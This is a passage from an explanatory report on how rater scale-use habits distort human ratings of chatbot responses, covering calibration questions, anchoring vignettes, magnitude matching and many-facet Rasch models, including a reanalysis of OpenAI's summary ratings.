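Benjamin and colleagues tested how far people's habits in using a scale carry over from one subject to another by giving 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects. They estimated how well a person's scale use on 59 of the subjects predicted their scale use on the remaining one. On average, it explained 56% of the variation at one point on the scale and 60% at another. When they kept only vignettes and left out those about public matters such as government corruption, the figure rose to about 76%.

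The rise may mean that people use the scale more consistently when all the questions are about everyday life. Or the vignettes may share a fault, such as respondents imagining their own circumstances into every story, which would make their answers look consistent for reasons unrelated to how they use the scale. The same doubt applies to another result. People's average rating of their own life had a correlation of 0.39 with their average answer to the vignettes, but only 0.12 with their average answer to the visual questions.

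If the three-fifths figure holds for AI ratings, a correction that uses only circles and lines will miss a large part of the difference in how raters use the scale. The correction is still useful, but a developer can't assume that any remaining gap between raters is a difference of opinion.

#### Habits that change over time

After a median of seven weeks, 2,472 of the respondents answered the 18 questions again. About 55% of the variation in the shift (how high or low people scored overall) had persisted, compared with nearly 90% of the variation in the stretch (how widely they spread their scores). A shift measured in January is therefore a poor basis for correcting a rater's scores in March.

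#### Checking the correction against height and weight

Benjamin and colleagues tested the correction on height and weight, which can be measured. Respondents rated their own height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, gave it in feet and inches. If only scale use and random error made the two answers differ, a one-standard-deviation difference in actual height would correspond to a one-standard-deviation difference in the corrected rating. The difference in the rating was 0.49 standard deviations before the correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

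Some of this improvement comes from removing random error, because the corrected figures use a standard deviation with that error already removed. A newer version of the study, with about 10,000 people from a nationally representative panel, shows a smaller gain for height. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, gives the new results in its *Workshop Summary* (2026), an account of a meeting where Benjamin presented them. The correlation between measured and rated height rose from 0.49 to 0.60, and for weight from 0.23 to 0.51. Both versions support the correction, but height and weight are facts, so the check can't show that it works equally well for opinions.

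#### Which results changed

In the 2023 version, the correction hardly changed the estimated relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income or marriage. It changed the estimates for anxiety more. Married people rated their freedom from anxiety 4.7 points higher than otherwise similar people before the correction, and 3.1 points higher after it. The estimated effect of each step up in religious attendance halved, from 1.8 points to 0.9.

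The two questions differ because people answer them at different points on the slider. Life satisfaction averaged about 67, and demographic groups used the scale in much the same way near that level. Freedom from anxiety averaged about 54, where the groups used the scale differently. In AI ratings, anchors at one level of quality may therefore reveal little about how people use the scale at another.

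The correction also cut the estimated variance of life satisfaction from 662 to 274. Roughly four fifths of the reductions in variance came from removing response error, not from adjusting for scale use.

Caspar Kaiser, an economist who reviewed the study, considers the small effect on life satisfaction its most important result. In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), he writes that this result tentatively suggests scale use may be less of a problem than people feared. The newer data make this less certain. The Unjournal reports that correcting with vignettes about life satisfaction itself raised the coefficient on log income from 3.65 to 5.93 and changed the coefficient on unemployment from −5.83 to −7.21. Both the sample and the calibration questions were new, so it isn't clear which accounts for the larger effect.

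### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers used fictional people as anchors almost two decades before the calibration study. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) wanted to compare how much say people in different countries have in their government. Respondents rated their own say on a five-point scale from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say", then used the same scale to rate five fictional people who lack clean drinking water. At the high end, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to act and is going to win. At the low end, Moses cannot vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

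The simplest version of the method ignores the labels that respondents choose and looks only at where they place themselves among the characters. With three characters, Moses, Jane and Alison, the possible positions are:

1. Below Moses
2. Equal to Moses
3. Between Moses and Jane
4. Equal to Jane
5. Between Jane and Alison
6. Equal to Alison
7. Above Alison

A respondent who says "some say" for herself and "a lot of say" for Jane ranks below one who says "little say" for himself and "no say at all" for Jane. In general, J characters produce 2J + 1 positions. Some information is lost when respondents give two characters the same answer or put them in an unexpected order, so King and colleagues also built a statistical model that allows for random error. With the model, only some respondents need to answer the vignettes.

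They tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say, even though about 40% of them placed themselves below Moses. The correction reversed the order of the two countries. In the statistical model, the gap went from 0.67 standard deviations in China's favour to 0.36 in Mexico's.

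#### The two assumptions

King and colleagues name the two conditions that an anchor must meet. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents perceive the level described in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. Response consistency means that each person uses the answer categories the same way when rating the vignette characters as when rating themselves.

The comparison of China and Mexico is weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because we can check it only against what we already believe about the two countries. A survey of eyesight in China and Slovakia allowed a better check, because half of the respondents also took an eye test. A score of 6 metres is normal on this test, and higher scores are worse. The average was 10.8 in China and 8.0 in Slovakia. Yet in the survey, people in the two countries reported almost exactly the same difficulty with seeing. After correction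 with vignettes, the survey answers showed worse eyesight in China by 0.46 standard deviations. The eye test confirms the direction of this gap but not its size, because the two measures have different units, and this is only one pair of countries.

Vignette equivalence can fail when respondents interpret a story differently than its writers intended. While preparing their health questions, King and colleagues considered describing a person who could run 20 kilometres. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa said that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and so was less healthy than someone who could run only five.

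A less visible problem is that respondents who read the same vignette may rate different things, because no vignette describes a whole life. If it leaves out a character's income, a rich respondent may imagine a comfortable person and a poor respondent a struggling one. Respondents may also be unable to imagine circumstances very different from their own, and may differ in how much they feel for the character, as the economist Angus Deaton argued in 2011.

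Benjamin and colleagues have some evidence that respondents fill in gaps in the vignettes. Their main survey told people to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same. The follow-up asked about other people's lives and omitted that instruction. Answers in the two surveys correlated with respondents' ratings of their own lives to nearly the same degree, which suggests that people draw on their own circumstances even without being told to. At the 2026 workshop, Benjamin said that newer theoretical work had made him and his colleagues less worried. According to The Unjournal's summary, filling in the gaps invalidates the method only if respondents ignore the vignette entirely and rate their own situation instead.

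Response consistency can fail if people hold themselves to a different standard from the one they apply to characters. King and colleagues describe respondents who feel inferior to the people in the stories and so set a higher bar for saying that they themselves have "a lot of say". Deaton pointed out that the assumption can be tested, because a person whose situation is the same as a character's should rate the two alike. This test is hard to do for life satisfaction, because two lives are rarely the same in every way that matters. It would be easier for chatbot ratings, since a developer could describe an exchange the rater actually had, attribute it to somebody else, and compare the two scores.

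Kaiser doubts that any single question can fully satisfy both assumptions. Circles are better for common perception, while vignettes about the quality being rated are better for response consistency. A developer can use both kinds of anchor and check whether they lead to the same correction. If Omar rates both circles and vignettes low, there is a fairly strong case that he shifts his ratings down. If he rates only the vignettes low, he may have a habit specific to such questions or may be reading the stories differently from other raters.

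### Matching tastes to sounds

Taste researchers ran into a version of this problem in which the labels on the scale hid a real difference. Partly for genetic reasons, some people taste little or nothing when given a chemical called PROP, while others find it intensely bitter. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk coined the term "supertasters" for the people who experience tastes most intensely.

When people rate flavours on a scale with labels such as "weak" and "very strong", they tend to take "very strong" to mean very strong for a taste, judging by the tastes they know. A supertaster's strongest tastes are more intense than other people's, so "very strong" means a more intense sensation to a supertaster. As a result, people with very different sensations can give similar ratings.

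Bartoshuk and her colleagues dealt with this by asking people to judge tastes against something unrelated, often the loudness of tones. Suppose two people both call a drink "very strong", but one matches its bitterness to a 70-decibel tone and the other to an 80-decibel tone. Most people hear a ten-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so if the two people hear alike, the bitterness is about twice as intense for the second. This method, called magnitude matching, revealed differences between supertasters and others that ordinary labels had reduced or concealed.

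The method assumes that sensitivity to taste is unrelated to sensitivity to sound. Individuals can differ in how they hear, because those differences should average out when researchers compare large groups. But if supertasters also heard tones as louder, the match would again understate how much more intensely they taste. The assumption is plausible, but like Harsanyi's reply to Robbins, it presumes that there is no hidden difference.

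A simpler alternative is to change the labels. Bartoshuk's group developed a scale whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, so people rate a taste relative to pain, bright light and every other sensation. A version for liking runs from the strongest imaginable disliking of any kind to the strongest imaginable liking. In 2014, Bartoshuk, Derek Snyder and colleagues compared it with the nine-point scale that food companies use, which ends at "like extremely". The two scales were about equally good at showing which foods a given person preferred, but the new one was better for comparing groups. Supertasters rated their favourite foods higher on it, and their least favourite foods lower, than other people did.

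Standardizing would have removed this difference, because supertasters' ratings of food are more spread out than other people's. The result suggests that a wide spread can reflect stronger feelings, not only a tendency to use the ends of the scale. The wording of AI rating forms can also hide such differences. If the top of the slider reads "best possible chatbot response", an enthusiast and a person who finds all chatbots dull can both give their favourite the top rating. A top label that refers to any source of help, including a good human expert, would leave more room for the difference in their feelings to show.

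### Designing anchors for AI ratings

When raters apply written guidelines, the developer can anchor their ratings by mixing in responses that experts have already scored, as exam boards do with exam scripts. These responses make bad anchors when raters give their own opinions, because raters are entitled to disagree about them.

Anchors can badly distort the correction when raters' scores for them depend on taste. Suppose the developer picks responses 2 and 4 from the first table in the report as anchors, since they seem typical and most raters give them an 8. Ines gives both a 2 because they open with a disclaimer, which she loathes. The developer concludes that she scores six points too low and adds six to all her ratings. The two responses she dislikes now have an 8, the same as Ruth gave them, so the adjusted ratings no longer show her objection to disclaimers. Her 9 and 7 for the other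 two responses become 15 and 13, which are above the scale's maximum of 10.

The error is less obvious with Omar, who may dislike chatbot prose in general. If the anchors are also chatbot responses, he scores them low for the same reasons he scores the other responses low, and the correction removes his opinion along with his shift. Responses that several raters have scored are still useful for estimating severity.

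#### Which anchors to use

A vignette about a chatbot user is a reasonable compromise between a grey circle and a real response. For a slider that measures helpfulness, a developer could write three short stories about a person who needs the time of the last train home:

- Low: the chatbot gives the times for the wrong city, and the person notices only after missing the train.
- Medium: the chatbot first gives the weekday timetable on a Sunday, and corrects it when the person asks again.
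- High: the chatbot gives the right time at once, and the person catches the train.

Raters then use the ordinary slider to say how helpful the chatbot was to that person. The stories should state what the person wanted and what happened, without quoting the chatbot, because a quotation would bring in tone, length and disclaimers, which raters have tastes about. They should also be about a subject on which raters have no strong convictions, such as trains rather than abortion. Even so, Omar may think the high story deserves only a moderate score because any timetable would have done the job. A few visual questions on the same slider provide a check, because his view of chatbots can't influence his answers to them.

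The anchors should lie near the scores that real responses receive, because raters use different parts of the slider differently. King and colleagues likewise found that vignettes help most when they are close to respondents' own answers, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) develops further methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes. But anchors that are all close together give little information about how much each rater stretches the scale. If most responses score between 60 and 90, a sensible set might have several anchors in that range and a few around 30, with none so extreme that raters would want to score it beyond the end of the slider.

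#### How many anchors

For comparing large groups, a few anchors are enough. King and colleagues got much of the benefit from the first two or three well-chosen vignettes, and Benjamin's method needs at least two calibration questions. Correcting an individual takes many more, and we can work out roughly how many from the errors in Benjamin's survey. For a person with a stretch of 1, the random error in a single answer had a standard deviation of about 17.6 points, which combines differences in perception (7.1) with slips and other noise (16.1):

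√(7.1² + 16.1²) ≈ 17.6

The average of n answers has an error of 17.6/√n. True shifts had a standard deviation of 7.9, so the share of the variation in estimated shifts that reflects real differences between people is

7.9² / (7.9² + 17.6²/n)

| Anchors per rater | Typical error in the shift, in points | Share of variation that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2 | 38% |
| 5 | 7.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 67% |
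| 18 | 4.1 | 78% |
| 40 | 2.8 | 89% |

With three anchors, the typical error is larger than the typical shift, so correcting a rater by the full estimate would on average make the scores less accurate than leaving them alone. With five, about half the variation in the estimated shifts is noise, so an estimated shift of −20 justifies a correction of only about −10. The stretch is even harder to estimate. Even with 18 questions, its typical error was 0.27, while its true standard deviation was 0.29. Dividing a person's scores by such an uncertain number can produce extreme results, which is why Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics for the whole sample and advise against correcting each person's answers.

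Alberto Prati, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, suspects that the cost of extra questions is a crucial reason why vignettes have not caught on in large surveys. That cost is less of an obstacle for AI developers, whose raters often score hundreds of responses. Adding 18 anchors to a batch of 300 responses makes the work 6% longer. The stretch is stable, so the developer can estimate it by combining anchors from several months, but should estimate the shift from recent ones. Raters may answer more carefully or more erratically than Benjamin's respondents, so the developer should replace the 17.6 with a figure from repeated anchors once it has enough of them.

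#### Where to put them and how to check them

Anchors should use the same slider, with the same labels, as the real responses. King and colleagues recommend asking people about themselves first and then showing the vignettes in random order, because seeing the vignettes first might change how people use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues randomized which came first. Neither arrangement would detect a rater becoming harsher over a long session. It would be better to spread the anchors through the session, in an order that differs between raters, with a few real responses before the first anchor.

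Before relying on the anchors, the developer should try them on a small group and ask people to explain their scores, which is how King and colleagues discovered the trouble with the 20-kilometre runner. If many people rank the low story above the medium one, it probably needs rewriting. Some reversals are inevitable, though. In Benjamin's survey, respondents put the three questions in a set in the intended order only 68% of the time, and random error can account for much of the misordering.

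Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, proposes repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results are stable, people probably perceive the questions in the same way. A developer could estimate Omar's shift from the train stories, then from recipe stories, then from circles. If only the recipe stories make him look severe, he may have views about recipes, and the developer should leave those stories out. The same comparison is worth making between groups of raters before using anchors to adjust a gap between them.

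The height test also has an equivalent for chatbots. Raters can use the slider to say how long each response is, and the developer can compare their ratings with the word counts. If correcting for scale use brings the two closer together, the anchors have captured something real about how raters use the slider. The anchors may still fail to correct ratings of helpfulness, and they don't show that the steps on the slider are equal. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) found that people depart only mildly from equal steps when they answer surveys. In the more than 30,000 published estimates it re-examined, such departures rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, but they made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. A developer can therefore trust a finding that Omar has a lower opinion of chatbots than Ruth more than a finding that his opinion is twice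 as far below average as somebody else's.

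## Estimating how severe each rater is

Without calibration questions, a developer can still measure how harshly Omar scores compared with other raters if he and they have scored some of the same responses. Exam researchers usually do this with the many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre published in 1989. It extends Georg Rasch's model, in which a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version adds other influences on a score, called facets, such as the rater's severity.

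### From quality to a score

Suppose rater j scores response i on criterion c, for example accuracy. Let P(k) be the probability that the rater gives score k, and P(k−1) the probability of the score just below it. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the higher score against the lower. In the model, the natural logarithm of these odds is

ln[P(k) / P(k−1)] = q_i − d_c − r_j − t_k

- q_i is the quality of the response.
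- d_c is the difficulty of the criterion. If raters give high scores for accuracy less readily than for clarity, accuracy is the more difficult criterion.
- r_j is the severity of the rater.
- t_k is the threshold for the step from k−1 to k. When quality minus difficulty minus severity equals t_k, the two scores are equally likely.

All four are in logits, and a rise of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

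Only differences between these values affect the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe guide for language examiners by Thomas Eckes, sets the average severity and the average difficulty to zero. A rater with a severity of 1 is then one logit harsher than the panel's average. If the whole panel is harsh, the estimates will not show it, so the guide advises bringing in benchmark ratings from outside.

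Take a scale from 1 to 4 with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, a response of quality 1, and a criterion of difficulty 0. Let Ruth be a mild rater with a severity of −1, and Omar a severe one with a severity of 1. For Ruth, quality minus difficulty minus severity is 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2. Subtracting each threshold in turn gives the log-odds of each step up the scale:

- 2 rather than 1: 2 − (−2) = 4
- 3 rather than 2: 2 − 0 = 2
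- 4 rather than 3: 2 − 2 = 0

To turn these into probabilities, we give score 1 a weight of 1, then multiply by e⁴, e² and e⁰ in turn to get the weights for scores 2, 3 and 4. The weights are 1, 54.6, 403.4 and 403.4, which add up to 862.4. Ruth's probability of giving a 4 is therefore 403.4 / 862.4, or 47%.

For Omar, the starting value is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the steps are 2, 0 and −2. The weights are 1, 7.4, 7.4 and 1, so his probability of giving a 4 is 1 / 16.8, or 6%.

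| Rater | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (severity −1) | 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 3.40 |
| Average rater (severity 0) | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 2.98 |
| Omar (severity 1) | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 2.50 |

Exam researchers call the 2.98 in the middle row the fair score, which is the score expected from a rater of average severity. Reporting it is the usual way to correct for severity, but a developer can also leave the scores unchanged and use severity as an input to the reward model.

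Ruth and Omar are 0.90 points apart on this response. On an excellent one, with a quality of 4, their expected scores are only 0.24 points apart (3.95 and 3.71) because Ruth can't go above the top of the scale. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a rater's scores doesn't account for this narrowing. It can also produce impossible scores, like the 15 out of 10 that Ines received after a bad choice of anchors.

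### How much severity matters in an exam

The Council of Europe guide applies the model to an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen specialists trained on the exam's guidelines scored essays by 307 candidates on a four-level scale, with two raters for each essay. The harshest and most lenient raters differed in severity by 4.64 logits. This means that, for the same essay and criterion, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 100 times the harshest rater's.

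One candidate happened to get the two harshest raters. The average of their scores rounded to the second-highest level, while the fair score rounded to the highest. In all, 53 candidates, or 17%, would have received a different level if the exam had used fair scores.

The two harshest raters gave the same score to 12 of the 20 essays they both rated, one of the highest agreement rates on the panel. A developer who judged raters by how often they agreed with a partner would have trusted these two more than most. One of them shared 21 essays with a lenient rater, and that pair agreed on only five. The lenient rater never gave the lower score, which suggests a difference in severity more than carelessness.

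### Why raters must overlap

Suppose that Ruth and Ines score only chatbot A, that Omar and a fourth rater, Karim, score only chatbot B, and that B gets lower scores. Either B is worse or its raters are harsher. To see why the scores can't settle this, add any number m to the quality of all B's responses and to the severity of both its raters:

(q_i + m) − (r_j + m) = q_i − r_j

Every prediction stays the same no matter how many ratings the four raters supply. *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for Linacre's Winsteps software, warns that in this situation the program reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions. The standard errors and measures of fit look normal, so an analyst who misses the warning may compare numbers that don't share a zero point.

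Overlap removes this ambiguity, even when it is indirect. If Ruth and Ines score some of the same responses, and Ines and Omar score others in common, the model can compare Ruth with Omar. In the German exam, the pairs of raters would have formed three unconnected groups without one additional rater, who scored two of the essays assigned to each of the other 17. Those 34 essays connected the whole panel.

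In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend that all raters score a common set of responses if most responses will get only one rating. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did something similar on a large scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. About 10,000 crowd workers labeled 50,000 social media comments for hate speech. A reference set of 80 comments, chosen to represent eight levels from support for genocide to counterspeech, helped to link the workers.

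One shared response is mathematically enough to compare two raters' severity, but a rater's like or dislike of that response can then look like leniency or severity, as it can with badly chosen anchors. A common set should therefore contain many responses of different kinds.

If the developer has already collected the ratings and the two groups of raters don't overlap, the developer can only put their ratings on a common scale by adding an assumption. One option is to assume that the two chatbots are equally good, but that presupposes the answer to the question being studied. Another is to assume that the two groups are equally severe on average, which is reasonable if the developer assigned many raters to the chatbots at random. With only two raters per chatbot, random assignment could easily put the harsher raters together.

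### Raters who prefer the middle or the ends

In the worked example, Ruth and Omar had the same thresholds. Giving each rater separate thresholds allows for raters who avoid or favour extreme scores. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, explain that a rater who prefers the middle scores has thresholds that are far apart, because a wide range of quality falls into those scores. A rater who prefers the ends has thresholds that are close together.

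A rater of average severity with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2 has a 21% chance of giving the response of quality 1 a 4. The chance is 3.5% for an equally severe rater with thresholds of −4, 0 and 4, and 41% for one with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds is therefore a simple measure of how strongly the rater prefers the middle of the scale. Eckes and Jin also use a model with fewer parameters, which multiplies one shared set of thresholds by a single number for each rater.

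Severity and preference for the middle of the scale were only moderately correlated in one writing exam and uncorrelated in another, so correcting for severity alone misses the habit of scoring near the middle. Accounting for that habit changed the candidates' rankings. But wide thresholds, like a small stretch, can reflect either a habit or an opinion.

Separate thresholds also require a lot of data. The Council of Europe guide cites a rule of thumb of at least ten ratings in each category. On a seven-point scale, that means at least 70 ratings per rater, and more if the rater uses some categories less often than others.

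### Reranking OpenAI's summarizing systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model, with separate thresholds for each rater, to reanalyse ratings that OpenAI had collected while developing reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters produced 6,312 ratings of news article summaries, on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which they call policies and I will call systems. Most were language models, but one was a set of human-written reference summaries and another took the first three sentences of each article.

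Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, with quadratic weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. This measure corrects for chance agreement, as Fleiss' kappa does, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values partly to the raters often giving 7s, which left little variation in the scores. On accuracy, the raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

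Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale for many systems.

The correction changed the ranking. T5, a large model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average of the language models. A model trained on reference summaries from the same news sources came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, that human-feedback model and a smaller one of the same kind ranked above every other model and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores had misrepresented the systems, because some had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or preferred the middle of the scale.

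#### Could severity have caused the reordering?

Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A rater who is always one logit too harsh therefore lowers all 19 systems by about the same amount, so removing that logit should hardly change their order. Severity could have reordered the systems only if the missing scores were spread unevenly across systems, or if raters were harsher on some systems than on others.

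The estimates show the same rater's severity varying from system to system, but some of this variation is probably noise. The 6,312 ratings, divided evenly among 15 raters and 19 systems, come to about 22 per rater per system, and the model has to estimate a severity and six thresholds from them. Even if each rating includes a score on all four criteria, a rater who mostly gives 7s won't have ten of each lower score.

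But some of the variation may be opinion. Rater 10 gave the leading human-feedback model low scores. If rater 10 disliked how that model writes, treating those scores as severity removed a judgment the raters were there to make.

Part of the reordering also has nothing to do with raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler model, without rater terms, to rounded average scores. In that analysis, the leading human-feedback model had already risen from third to second among the language models, so changing the scale was enough to move it past another model.

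#### Do the adjusted scores share a scale?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system, so each fit has its own zero point, and these coincide only under favourable conditions. Suppose systems A and B both produce summaries of quality 1. A has raters with severities of −1 and 0, and B has raters with severities of 0 and 1. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, both pairs of severities become −0.5 and 0.5. To keep the predictions unchanged, A's estimated quality must rise to 1.5 and B's must fall to 0.5. A now appears one logit better than B only because its raters are more lenient, which is the error the correction was supposed to remove.

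If the same raters score every system and are equally severe on all of them, the zero points coincide, but a severity correction would then change the ranking little. The size of the logit can also differ between fits, because it depends on how predictable the ratings are. If raters score one system more erratically, its estimates will be closer together.

Fitting a separate model to each system also wastes overlap between raters. Several raters scored 371 of the summaries, about 20 per system, and linking 15 raters in a chain takes at least 14 such summaries, each scored by the right pair. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider the overlap sufficient, partly because raters scored different summaries of the same article. That overlap doesn't help in a model of one system, which includes only one summary of each article.

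They tried to include system as a facet but could not estimate the model, probably because every summary belongs to exactly one system. Raising a system's value by any amount and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount gives the same predictions. The Winsteps manual describes the same problem for a student's ability and gender.

A single model without a system term would avoid this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted such a model to human ratings of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, with one severity estimate for each of the eight raters. This puts all the summaries on one scale, so the systems can be ranked by their summaries' average position on it. With OpenAI's data, this approach would use all 371 overlapping summaries at once.

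The new ranking should also be tested against chance. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score the same essays and ranked the models by their agreement with human scores. Although the models' severities differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the largest reversal in the ranking after adjusting for severity was 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Sunkavalli set that threshold with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to find out how large a reversal chance alone would produce. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no comparable test and call their results a proof of concept. Their finding that certain raters are harsh is fairly credible because it recurs across many systems, but the new order of the systems is weak evidence that the human-feedback models beat the human writers.

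### What the model treats as severity and as misfit

The basic model assumes that each response has one quality, which is the same for all raters. It also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays constant from one response to the next, as the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* points out. Newer versions relax these assumptions, and some can test whether a rater is harsher on particular kinds of response.

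If a model assumes that each item has a single quality shared by all raters, it counts a rater's consistently low opinion as severity. *VetScore* (2026) illustrates how easily the two are confused. In this study, students and practising vets scored how much harm each claim in AI answers to animal health questions could do. *VetScore* interprets an annotator's severity as sensitivity to potential harm, which is an opinion about the claims, but then concludes that the differences between annotators "reflect a different use of the scale". Either interpretation could be true, and the estimated severities would be the same.

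A rater's particular taste shows up as misfit instead. To measure misfit, the program subtracts the score the model predicts from each actual score, divides the difference by the expected spread, squares the result, and averages over the rater's scores. A value near 1 is normal, and analysts commonly accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

The first table of the report shows the effect on Omar and Ines, if we use points instead of logits and take Ruth's scores as the standard. Both average three points below Ruth, so each has a severity of three points and predicted scores of 6, 5, 4 and 5. Omar gave exactly those scores, but Ines gave 9, 2, 7 and 2, alternately three points above and three points below the predictions.

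Omar is an excellent rater by this measure, and the correction removes his entire difference from Ruth. If he does think poorly of chatbots, the fit statistics won't show it. Ines looks erratic. The correction raises all her scores by three and leaves her dislike of disclaimers visible, but a developer who drops raters with poor fit will lose that information. Kennedy and colleagues recommend using the model to find and remove low-quality labelers, which is sensible when people click at random but harmful when it excludes people like Ines.

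The Rasch tradition makes this loss more likely. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses a Rasch model to place language models on a human scale of hate speech, the tradition requires the data to fit the model rather than the model to fit the data. An analyst who follows this principle will tend to see a rater who consistently disagrees with the others as a fault in the data.

### Why exam researchers accept these assumptions

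There is a good defence of adjusting for severity when trained raters use a rubric. Like the English exam boards, language examiners want to remove the effect of a rater's low opinion as well as any habit of giving low scores. The Council of Europe guide calls differences between raters "construct-irrelevant variance", meaning variation unrelated to what the exam measures.

The model also allows raters more independence than training them until they agree would. Training makes individual raters more consistent but rarely makes them equally severe, as the 18 German specialists show. Pressure to agree can make scores worse if it leads raters to judge superficial features that are easy to agree on. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an independent expert, not a "scoring machine". Raters may keep their own level of severity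 if they apply it consistently, and the model adjusts for it.

This defence applies better to some of OpenAI's criteria than to others. Under the accuracy rubric, a summary can score at most 5 if it contains anything that the article does not. A rater who gives such a summary a 7, or marks down a fully accurate one for being dull, has made a mistake. Under the rubric for overall quality, raters judge how good the summary is and give it a low score if there are many ways to improve it. Two careful raters could follow that instruction and keep giving different scores, because one expects more of a summary.

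This defense fits the hate speech data less well. In those data, a rater with high severity sees less hate than others do in the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that labelers differ in knowledge, context and ideology, yet they call the estimated differences in severity "survey interpretation bias" and remove them. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to apply the eight written levels evenly, but it discards information that a developer needs to learn how hateful different people find a comment.

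## Testing whether low scores reflect real disagreement

Once a model has estimated that Omar scores three points below the other raters, the developer can look for the reason. It makes sense to start with repeated items, which take little work and show whether his scores are stable enough to need explaining. The developer can then use anchors, and after that compare the gap across different kinds of response. Choices and written reasons take the most work, so the developer can save them for raters whose scores are still unexplained.

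### Does the rater give the same score again?

Suppose Omar scores the same response twice, a week apart. If nothing about him has changed, the scoring equation from the first section gives

second score − first score = e₂ − e₁

When Omar rates the same item twice, his shift, general opinion and particular taste are the same both times, so the two ratings differ only by random error. Repetition therefore can't separate scale use from opinion, because he would repeat a habit of writing low numbers as consistently as a low opinion.

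Having a rater score the same responses twice shows whether a gap could be due to chance. If the differences between Omar's first and second scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the error in a single score is 1.4/√2, or about 1 point. The error in his average over 40 responses is then 1/√40, or about 0.16 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 points between his average and the other raters', but not a gap of 3 points.

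Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. At least 20 other items should separate an item from its repeat, so that raters don't rely on remembering their first answer. On a 100-point scale, they count a difference of up to 15 points between the two scores as consistent and one above 30 as inconsistent.

Raters can be consistent and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged on a five-point scale how similar two AI responses were, and later judged some of the pairs again in reverse order. The repeated scores were all within one point of the originals, whereas random scores would be that close only about half the time. Yet raters agreed little with one another about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33). They seem to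 have had consistent but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

Slight preferences are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", the rate was 59% (17 of 29), not far from chance.

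#### Scores without an opinion behind them

Researchers who study surveys call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which a participant had scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They then judged what lay behind each case:

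| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection is not good | 63 and 85 |

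A person forms a constructed preference on the spot, so the noncommittal answer may seem balanced to them on one occasion and evasive on another. A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for instance when a participant scores a response without reading it.

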